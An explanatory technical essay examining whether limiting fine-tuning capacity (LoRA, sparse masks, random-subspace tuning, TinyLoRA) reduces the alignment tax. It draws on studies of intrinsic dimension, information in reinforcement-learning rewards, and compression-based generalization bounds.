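# Does restricting fine-tuning capacity reduce the alignment tax, and why

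## The alignment tax and the ways of restricting fine-tuning

The alignment tax is the drop in a language model's other abilities that comes from training it to follow instructions, satisfy human preferences or refuse harmful requests. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities, from translation to writing code. Developers then train it on far less data to turn it into an assistant, which is called fine-tuning. Both stages adjust the same numbers, the model's weights or parameters, so fine-tuning can damage abilities the model gained in pretraining. If a model follows instructions better after fine-tuning but translates worse than it did before, the drop in its translation score is part of its alignment tax.

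One explanation for the alignment tax is that fine-tuning changes too much of the model. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every weight, though the new behaviour may need only a small adjustment, and the excess change damages unrelated abilities. If so, developers could lower the tax by limiting what training can change. This proposal conflates two questions: whether restricting fine-tuning lowers the tax for the same gain in alignment and, if it does, whether the number of trainable parameters is the reason.

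### Early measurements

The term goes back to the first attempts to make general assistants out of language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, described a general concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, and measured it for a very mild intervention. The researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question. They also trained models to behave as if those conversations were always there, which they called context distillation. On two Python coding tests, the added text made small models clearly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with it. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both interventions lowered scores slightly at every model size, though changing the questions' format affected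 scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that these results did not show that stronger interventions would leave performance intact.

Within months, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a heavier method, which became standard, for turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and the model learned to reproduce them token by token. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. Finally, the language model wrote its own answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

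A reward model is only a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a language model can drift into strange text that happens to score highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the supervised model from which PPO started. The average of the logarithm over π's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from π₀. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations still use this penalty.

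Lambert also covers DPO (direct preference optimization), a simpler method from 2023 that needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Its data are pairs of answers to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and its loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains counted from a frozen copy of the starting model. The pull towards that copy, which PPO gets from an explicit penalty, is already inside the DPO loss.

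Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the scores of the largest models show that several older abilities declined. Each prompt in these tests included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
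| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage, F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation, % correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

PPO reduced the model's SQuADv2 score by a quarter and its translation score by a third, but accuracy on RTE, a test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, rose from 61% to 71%.

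The last column shows results for the remedy of Ouyang and colleagues, who also trained the model on next-token prediction alongside each PPO update, using text from GPT-3's pretraining data. This recovered most of the performance lost in the table and hardly changed how often contractors preferred the model's answers. It helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1, and the PPO model with added pretraining data 15.2.

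Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses with the KL penalty alone, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at a hundred times its usual strength, the penalty failed to restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty may have helped so little because it applies only to answers to the training prompts and doesn't directly limit how the model handles a DROP passage.

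Both runs in the PPO columns could change every weight in the model, yet their alignment taxes were very different, so fine-tuning capacity alone does not determine the size of the tax. GPT-3 and the original form of the three-step recipe are long out of date, but researchers have since measured the tax in reasoning models, where training to refuse harmful requests can lower accuracy in mathematics and science.

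### Full fine-tuning and its restricted forms

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW, and methods differ in which updates ΔW they allow. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values and allows any update, so every entry of W can change.

The most widely used restriction is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save money. A full fine-tune of GPT-3 produces a second set of 175 billion weights for every task, and Hu and colleagues wanted something cheaper to train and store. They kept W frozen and trained only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

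W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The developer sets the rank r in advance, and the constant α scales the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W, so the finished model runs no slower than the original.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), a survey, calls LoRA the de facto standard for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It gives the number of trainable parameters for an m by n weight matrix as (m + n)r, where r is the adapter's rank, compared with mn for the whole matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 trainable parameters, or one for every 256 weights, and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192, or one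 for every 2,048. The total for a model also depends on how many of its matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text. With rank-4 adapters on two types of attention matrix, the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A sparse mask instead restricts training to some individual weights and keeps all others at their exact old values. The choice of weights can follow a fixed rule, as in BitFit, which trains only the constants a layer adds to its output. In Hu and colleagues' comparison using RoBERTa, a small language model, BitFit trained about 0.1 million of the 125 million parameters. The choice can also follow an estimate of which weights matter for the new task.

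Random-subspace tuning is mainly a way to measure how much fine-tuning capacity a task needs. The experimenter draws a fixed random matrix P and writes the whole model's weights as θ + Pz, where θ holds the pretrained values and z is a short list of trainable numbers. Each number in z moves all the weights at once, in fixed random proportions. If a few hundred numbers are enough to learn a task, the task needs little capacity. Hu and colleagues drew the idea for LoRA from work of this kind published in 2018 and 2020, and hypothesized that the useful update to each matrix would also have low rank.

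Of these methods, only the sparse mask limits its changes to a small part of the model. A rank-1 adapter generally changes every one of the 16.8 million weights in its matrix, in a pattern determined by 8,192 numbers. A mask that frees only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal leaves more than 99.9% of the matrix untouched, yet it can produce an update of full rank. An argument that low-rank updates preserve old abilities therefore does not automatically apply to sparse updates, or vice versa, even when the number of trainable parameters is the same.

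### What rank measures

An update ΔW to a layer's weight matrix W adds a vector to the layer's output that depends on the layer's input. A rank-1 update depends on only one feature of the input, a weighted sum of its entries, and can add only multiples of one fixed vector to the output. A rank-r update is a sum of r such updates. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) points out that W + ΔW may still have full rank when ΔW does not, so the limit applies to the change rather than to the model itself.

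Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components at right angles to each other, and their strengths are its singular values. Rank counts these components equally, while stable rank takes their strengths into account. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squared entries) divided by the square of the largest singular value. If a rank-8 update has eight equal singular values, its stable rank is 8. If one is 10 and the other seven are 1, its stable rank is 107/100, or 1.07, and for most purposes the update acts in a single direction.

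A LoRA adapter with a high rank setting may not use all of that rank. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examined updates to RoBERTa after training on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It measured their effective rank, which is related to stable rank and also discounts weak components. Full fine-tuning produced updates with an effective rank above 400. A LoRA adapter with r = 768 stayed below 50 with α fixed at 8, but came out much higher with α set to twice the rank.

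LoRA scales its update by α/r because a larger r adds more components to the sum. Without this factor, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, each change of rank would also change how strongly training changes the model. But dividing by r can overcorrect, because components that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, and their sum grows more like the square root of r. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that the original scaling held back the high-rank adapters in Hu and colleagues' tests, and may have led them to conclude too quickly that ranks of 4 to 16 were enough. Comparing rank 8 with rank 64 under this formula may therefore also mean comparing two strengths of training.

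The rank of an update also doesn't limit its size. A rank-1 update can wreck a model if its singular value is huge, while a full-rank update can leave the model almost unchanged if its singular values are all tiny.

### The hypothesis in four claims

Hu and colleagues offered LoRA as a saving. The idea that it also protects a model came from a familiar principle in statistics, that a method with less freedom has less opportunity to go wrong. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives a current version: confining the update to fewer dimensions can act as implicit regularisation, while needlessly large ranks may bring "excessive flexibility" and harm stability and generalisation. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns of redundant degrees of freedom. Both works offer this as motivation for choosing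 ranks carefully, and neither passage is about the alignment tax. Applied to the tax, the idea becomes a chain of four claims:

1. The new behaviour needs only a small update.
2. Full fine-tuning makes a larger update than the behaviour needs.
3. The excess does the damage to older abilities.
4. Restricting capacity removes the excess and keeps the gain in alignment.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. The effective ranks above 400 in RoBERTa are consistent with the claim that full fine-tuning makes a larger update than necessary, but a broad update could be harmless if most of its components are weak or act on inputs that no old ability depends on. The damage could also come from the useful part of the update. If refusing a dangerous chemistry question and answering a harmless one rely on the same features, even a minimal update for refusal will disrupt the harmless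 answer, and limiting capacity will not separate the two behaviors.

"Small" is also ambiguous. It can mean few trainable parameters, few directions, few bits of information or a short distance from the original weights, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Even when a restricted run preserves more of the model's capabilities, the restriction may not be the cause, since the run may also have used a different learning rate or ended with outputs closer to the original model's.

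### Comparing methods at equal gain

Any restriction tight enough to block the new behaviour will also prevent any forgetting, so a lower alignment tax means little without knowing how much the model gained. Suppose full fine-tuning produces a model that people prefer 70% of the time and that has lost 5 points in mathematics, while a LoRA run produces 60% and a loss of 2 points. The full run may have reached 60% halfway through training with a loss of only 1 point, in which case stopping there would have matched LoRA's gain with half the loss.

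Comparing the methods fairly requires training each one at many settings and plotting every model by its alignment gain and retained ability. A model is on its method's Pareto front if no other model from that method does at least as well on both measures and better on one. A restriction helps if its models lie beyond the front of full fine-tuning, retaining more ability at the same alignment gain. If they lie further along the same front, the restriction retains more ability only by giving up alignment gain, the same trade-off available with full fine-tuning.

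In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared remedies using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first tuned it to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled answers, kept the ones a reward model scored highest, and trained on those. They measured the tax relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their figures exclude any loss from instruction tuning. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense question answering improved at first and declined later, so the size of the tax depended on when training stopped.

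The remedies they tried included LoRA, early stopping, penalties on the distance between old and new weights, and training the model to imitate its former outputs. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Model averaging, which takes a fully fine-tuned model and moves its weights part of the way back towards their old values, achieved a better trade-off between reward and tax than nearly all the others. It does not restrict the number of trainable parameters. Moving the weights halfway back halves the change to each one without altering the direction or rank of the update.

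## How few trainable parameters fine-tuning needs

The claim that a new behaviour needs only a small update is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can keep cutting the number of trainable parameters until training stops working. On some tasks, training has worked with only a few hundred trainable parameters in a model with hundreds of millions or billions of weights, and in one case with 13.

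### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced random-subspace tuning, using small networks that they trained from scratch. A network with D weights corresponds to a single point θ in a space of D dimensions, and ordinary training can move that point in any direction. Li and colleagues let it move only within a random slice of the space:

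θ = θ₀ + Pv

θ₀ is the vector of the network's starting weights, P is the fixed random matrix, with D rows and d columns, and v is the list of d trainable numbers. The network begins at θ₀ because v starts at zero. Training changes only v, so the weights can move in only d directions, however many weights the network has. The experimenter repeats the training with increasing values of d until the network performs well enough. The smallest d that works is the task's intrinsic dimension.

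Li and colleagues used a toy problem to explain why a random slice can contain a good network. The problem is to find 1,000 numbers such that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. With ten conditions on 1,000 numbers, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. A random ten-dimensional slice almost always meets a solution set that large, just as a random line in ordinary space almost always crosses a given plane. A nine-dimensional slice almost always misses it, as two random lines miss each other. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the number of conditions that training has to satisfy.

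The solutions of a real network don't form such a tidy set, so its intrinsic dimension depends on what the experimenter counts as good enough. Li and colleagues used 90% of the score that ordinary training reaches, because matching the full score sometimes took nearly as many dimensions as the network had weights. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) defined intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the solution set with probability one. They proved that this equals the full number of weights whenever the solution set is bounded, and suggested accepting near-solutions or a slightly lower probability in practice.

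By the 90% rule, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to learn to recognise handwritten digits. Li and colleagues then varied the depth and width of such networks. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. It depended far more on the task. Balancing a pole took 4 dimensions, and the video game Pong took about 6,000. When they shuffled the digit labels, so that a network had to memorise 50,000 arbitrary answers, it needed 190,000 dimensions. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could establish only that the figure was above 500,000. So neural networks don't always have a low intrinsic dimension, and learning many unrelated facts can require a lot of capacity.

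### Pretrained language models

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. They wanted to know why developers could fine-tune hundreds of millions of weights on a few thousand examples and still get a good model. In their main tests, models judged whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) or whether two questions do (QQP, about 363,000). For each model and task, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried several learning rates for each.

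Storing an ordinary random matrix P for RoBERTa-Large would have taken 1.42 terabytes at d = 1,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues instead used a fast transform that imitates a random projection and needs very little memory. In a second version of the method they also spent a few of the d numbers on a separate scale for each layer, so that training could concentrate the change where it was most useful. This version usually needed fewer parameters. It gave the following intrinsic dimensions:

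| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 207 parameters for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC fit in less than a kilobyte. But the 90% mark is easier to reach than it sounds, because it is 90% of full fine-tuning's score, not 90% of its improvement over guessing. If guessing gets half the answers right and full fine-tuning gets 90% right, the mark is 81%, which is a little over three quarters of the improvement. However, random directions are a crude choice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues thought the true minimum was likely much lower.

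To find out where the low dimension came from, they also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily, although pretraining never used data from those tasks. Harder tasks, such as the inference test ANLI, needed more dimensions throughout than easier ones, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive.

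*How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, a theoretical analysis of training in random subspaces, helps explain the fall. The chance of reaching a given loss jumps from almost zero to almost one as the subspace dimension d passes a threshold. That threshold is lower when training starts from a lower loss, and higher when the target loss is lower. So if pretraining leaves a model with less to learn about a task, fine-tuning should need fewer directions.

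Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that larger models had lower intrinsic dimensions. The trend held on MRPC across BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and several other families, and it appeared on other datasets too. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because they used existing models that also differed in pretraining. Training a matched series would have cost too much.

### Reasoning with 13 parameters

All of these tasks ask a model to choose between a few labels. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, asked how small an update could improve a modern model's mathematics. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They went far lower with a method called TinyLoRA:

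W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V hold the r strongest rank-one components of the original matrix W, and stay frozen. Each Pᵢ is a small random r × r matrix, also frozen, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. The update therefore recombines components that W already has. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because larger values made the results worse. Even with one number per matrix, a model with 80 layers and seven adapted matrices in each would have 560 trainable parameters, so they let many matrices share the same v. If every adapted matrix shares it, the whole model can have a single trainable parameter.

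They trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no learned reward model when a program can check the answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the solutions that scored above the group's average. At each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaging over three random seeds.

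On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% with 13 parameters, which occupy 26 bytes, and 95% with 120. How impressive this is depends on where the model started. Morris and colleagues give its untrained score as 76% in one place and as 88.2% in another, where they took the figure from an earlier study, so the 13 parameters added either 15 points or about 3. Their second experiment leaves more room for improvement. It trained the model on 8,523 hard competition-style problems and tested it on six benchmarks, three of which appear here with the average of all six:

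| Trainable parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 54.4 |
| 6,272 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 53.8 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of full fine-tuning's average gain, and training 196 produced 87% of it. Other models needed more trainable parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version got less than a third of the full gain from 16 parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B-Math got less than a third from 196 and only four fifths from 100,352. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to come within 5% of their best performance. Aghajanyan and colleagues had seen the same trend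 in much smaller models.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With 100 trainable parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60% on GSM8K and a Qwen of the same size scored 74%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that fine-tuning mainly changed the style of their answers, such as by making them longer. If so, 13 parameters are enough to bring out an ability the model already has, which requires much less than teaching it a new one.

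Supervised fine-tuning did far worse at these sizes. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn under each method. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording and layout that don't affect whether the answer is right. The training signal doesn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the model uses capacity on all of them. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to correct answers are consistently associated with high rewards, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out over many samples.

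This is a hypothesis, and the experiment changed both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might give different results. The result still matters for the alignment tax, because turning a model into an assistant usually begins with supervised examples. A tiny adapter that works for reinforcement learning on mathematics may be much too small for that stage.

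There is also evidence on instruction following itself, though it is measured in bits instead of parameters. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimated the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to a model's weights. No one can compute that length exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. They built such programs from compressed training data, small adapters and prompts, for mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

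The program length needed depended heavily on the starting model. With models fresh from pretraining, getting the best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. TinyLoRA's most striking results come from models that were already instruction-tuned, so they show how few parameters were needed to add mathematics training to a finished assistant, not that 13 parameters could turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

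### Counting the bits in a reward

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines had predicted that reinforcement learning would need little capacity. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) bases the prediction on how much information the rewards contain. In the simplest policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, each answer contributes an update of the form

G = S · A

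where S is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled answer more likely, and A, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better than average the answer scored. S depends on the model and on the text it happened to write, but not on what the reward favours. Everything the update can convey about the reward must therefore come through A. If A can take B distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, which is one bit if an answer is simply right or wrong. The size of the model makes no difference.

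In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each. At one bit per answer, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier work had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million sampled answers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce that result.

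A rank-1 adapter with enough capacity may still be unable to express the right update, or training may not find it, so the researchers tested this directly. They used a base Llama model because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics. On GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, rank-1 LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning, when each method used its best learning rate. They then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems. Models trained with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same rate, had similar scores on competition problems outside the training set, and learned to write longer solutions in which they checked their work and backtracked. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

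One bit per answer is an upper limit, and the real amount can be much lower. A model that never solves a problem gets the same reward every time and learns nothing from it. TinyLoRA's GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, which allows up to 90,000 bits, but the 13-parameter adapter that scored 91% could hold only 208 bits. Thinking Machines restrict the argument to policy gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more information from each attempt, for example by learning to predict the environment.

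The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses similar arithmetic to argue that reinforcement learning is wasteful. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, objects that counting bits is too crude to predict how much a model will learn, because it ignores what the bits are about. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which is hard to explain by counting bits. Training a model on its own successful answers provides a signal at every token, yet it generally works less well than rewarding the model for success. In Beren's account, most of the signal in next-token prediction concerns details that don't affect success and acts as noise when success is the goal, while the few bits a reward supplies are all about the goal.

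Beren calls the account speculative but accepts the limit on bits. On this view, reinforcement learning succeeds when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and it could not teach a model a language from scratch. This view fits TinyLoRA's results well. It also means the capacity a training run needs depends on how close the model was to the desired behaviour at the start, so the number of answers in the run is a poor guide to that capacity.

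### From a small solution to a smaller tax

There is good evidence that a small update is enough for several classification tasks and for mathematics with checkable answers. But these studies measured how well models learned the new task, not whether they lost other abilities. Li and colleagues started from random weights, so their models had no earlier abilities to lose. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that their findings may not extend to science or creative writing.

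The existence of a small solution also doesn't show what full fine-tuning does. Aghajanyan and colleagues conceded that no one had proved that ordinary training stays within a low-dimensional subspace, though they thought experiments suggested it does. If it does, full fine-tuning already makes a small update, and there is little excess to remove. The limit on reward bits doesn't settle whether training stays in such a subspace, because it applies only to information about the reward. The direction S also depends on the text the model happened to sample, and can change billions of weights in ways unrelated to the reward.

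Training fewer parameters can even force a larger change to the weights. In the toy problem with 1,000 numbers, the shortest path leads straight to a solution when all the numbers can change. A random 100-dimensional slice contains only a small part of that direction, so the nearest solution within the slice is typically about three times as far from the starting point. A short distance doesn't guarantee safety either because, as Beren points out, a small change to a large model's weights can change its behaviour a great deal.

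Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, measured both the gain and the loss from training a behavior closer to a preference than to a test score. They used TinyLoRA to make a simulated robot carry objects higher. A 7-billion-parameter model controlled the robot by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained adapters of 8 to 384 parameters on two tasks, rewarding height but penalizing failure, then tested the robot on eight tasks not used in training. They trained some adapters with GRPO and others with an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and keeps moving towards the best.

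The robot originally succeeded at the eight other tasks 96% of the time, but training a few hundred parameters destroyed most of that ability. The adapter that raised its carrying height most under evolutionary search had 256 parameters and cut the success rate on those tasks to 24%. The most effective GRPO adapter had 384 parameters and cut it to 37%.

Scaling an update down recovered much of the loss, as model averaging did for Lin and colleagues. It also let Tcheng and Zhu compare adapters at equal retention. They scaled back each GRPO adapter until the robot succeeded at 90% of the other tasks. At that level, 8 parameters raised the carrying height by about 3 millimetres, 128 by 26, 256 by 36 and 384 by 28. Up to 256 parameters, more capacity generally meant a larger gain for the same loss, the reverse of what the restriction hypothesis predicts. Evolutionary search did best at about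 100 parameters. Tcheng and Zhu trained each adapter only once and did not include full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the improvement would continue up to billions of parameters or reverse before then.

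## What compression bounds say about lost capabilities

A fine-tuned model has to work on requests that weren't in its training data. Statistical learning theory can guarantee this when the update has a short description, because a short description leaves little room for memorising the training examples. The theory doesn't guarantee that a short update will preserve the model's other abilities unless we add an assumption about how those abilities are related to the new behaviour.

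### The basic bound

Training error is the share of the m training examples that the tuned model gets wrong, and test error is the share it would get wrong among new examples from the same source. If L bits are enough to write down the update, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ]

The proof of this bound starts with a single update, fixed before looking at the data. Its training error is an average over m independent examples, like the share of heads in m coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is more than t below the true error is at most exp(−2mt²). But fine-tuning picks an update because it does well on the training examples, and among enough candidates a few will do well by luck. The proof therefore has to limit the chance that any candidate's training error is more than t below its true error.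 There are 2ᴸ strings of L bits, so allowing each one a chance of δ/2ᴸ keeps the total to at most δ. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to δ/2ᴸ and solving for t gives the bound.

The L bits only need to describe the update. The pretrained weights and the random seed used to generate a projection matrix don't count toward L, provided that neither depends on the tuning data. This condition can fail in practice, for instance if the pretraining text contained the tuning problems.

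With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and 16 bits for each trainable parameter, the formula gives:

| Trainable parameters | Length of the update in bits | Largest gap between training and test error | Examples needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 208 | 0.09 | 7,400 |
| 200 | 3,200 | 0.33 | 111,000 |
| 3 million | 48 million | 41 | 1.7 billion |

The smallest adapter that worked well for Morris and colleagues has 13 parameters, while a rank-1 LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million. For the rank-1 adapter, the compression bound limits the error rate to 41, which is no restriction because an error rate can't exceed 1. The adapter can still generalise well. In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in mathematics, but the bound is too loose to explain why.

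A parameter takes up 16 bits in a file, but an adapter can hold less information than that per parameter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting it must come from stored information. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. The amount also depended on where the adapters were placed. With about 37,000 parameters, adapters in the attention layers stored 2.03 bits per parameter, and those in the MLP layers, which process each position of the text separately, stored 3.06. Counting 2.4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would lower the last bound in the table from 41 to about 16, which is still too loose to be useful.

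### From image classifiers to reasoning models

Compression bounds of this kind became popular as a way to explain why neural networks often generalise well despite having far more weights than training examples. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, proposed counting the parameters of a simpler network that behaves almost identically. Suppose the simpler network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs on the m training examples stay within a margin γ of the original's. The simpler network's error on new data is then at most the original's training error plus a term of order √(q log r / m). This training error also counts as wrong any answer that won by less than γ.

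Trained networks are compressible because they dampen noise. When Arora and colleagues added noise to one layer of an image classifier, its effect shrank rapidly in the layers above, so crude approximations of a layer did little harm. A matrix's stable rank limits the size of such an approximation, because dropping every component less than half as strong as the strongest leaves at most four times the stable rank. The resulting bound applies only to the compressed network, not the original. Arora and colleagues also allowed the compressed description to refer to a "helper string" fixed before training, such as the starting weights, so that only the difference from those weights needs compressing.

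Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning, with the pretrained weights and a random seed as the helper string. A model trained in a random subspace of d dimensions is already in compressed form, so the guarantee covers the model itself. In Theorem 1, they state that its test error exceeds its training error by at most a term of order √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples, however many weights the pretrained model has. The constant omitted from this term depends on the number of bits per parameter. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 parameters for the paraphrase task MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples. At 16 bits each, the basic bound allows a gap of 0.56, so even a perfect training score would guarantee only 44% accuracy, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. For the question-matching task QQP, with 774 parameters and 363,000 examples, the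 bound allows a gap of 0.11. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary full fine-tuning or to LoRA.

Another way to tighten the bound is to increase m. Earlier bounds for language models counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that only drastically compressed models got meaningful bounds, and those models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to tokens in a document because they depend on one another. The paper therefore uses Azuma's inequality, which only requires comparing each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. At 2 bits per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 billion bits, but with 1.2 trillion tokens the basic formula gives a gap of only about 0.06. This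 let Lotfi and colleagues bound whole models that people use. They guaranteed that LLaMA2-7B's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time.

This guarantee covers only new continuations of passages already in the dataset, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it is still informative because most passages can continue in many ways. In GPT-2 models of four sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on other language tasks.

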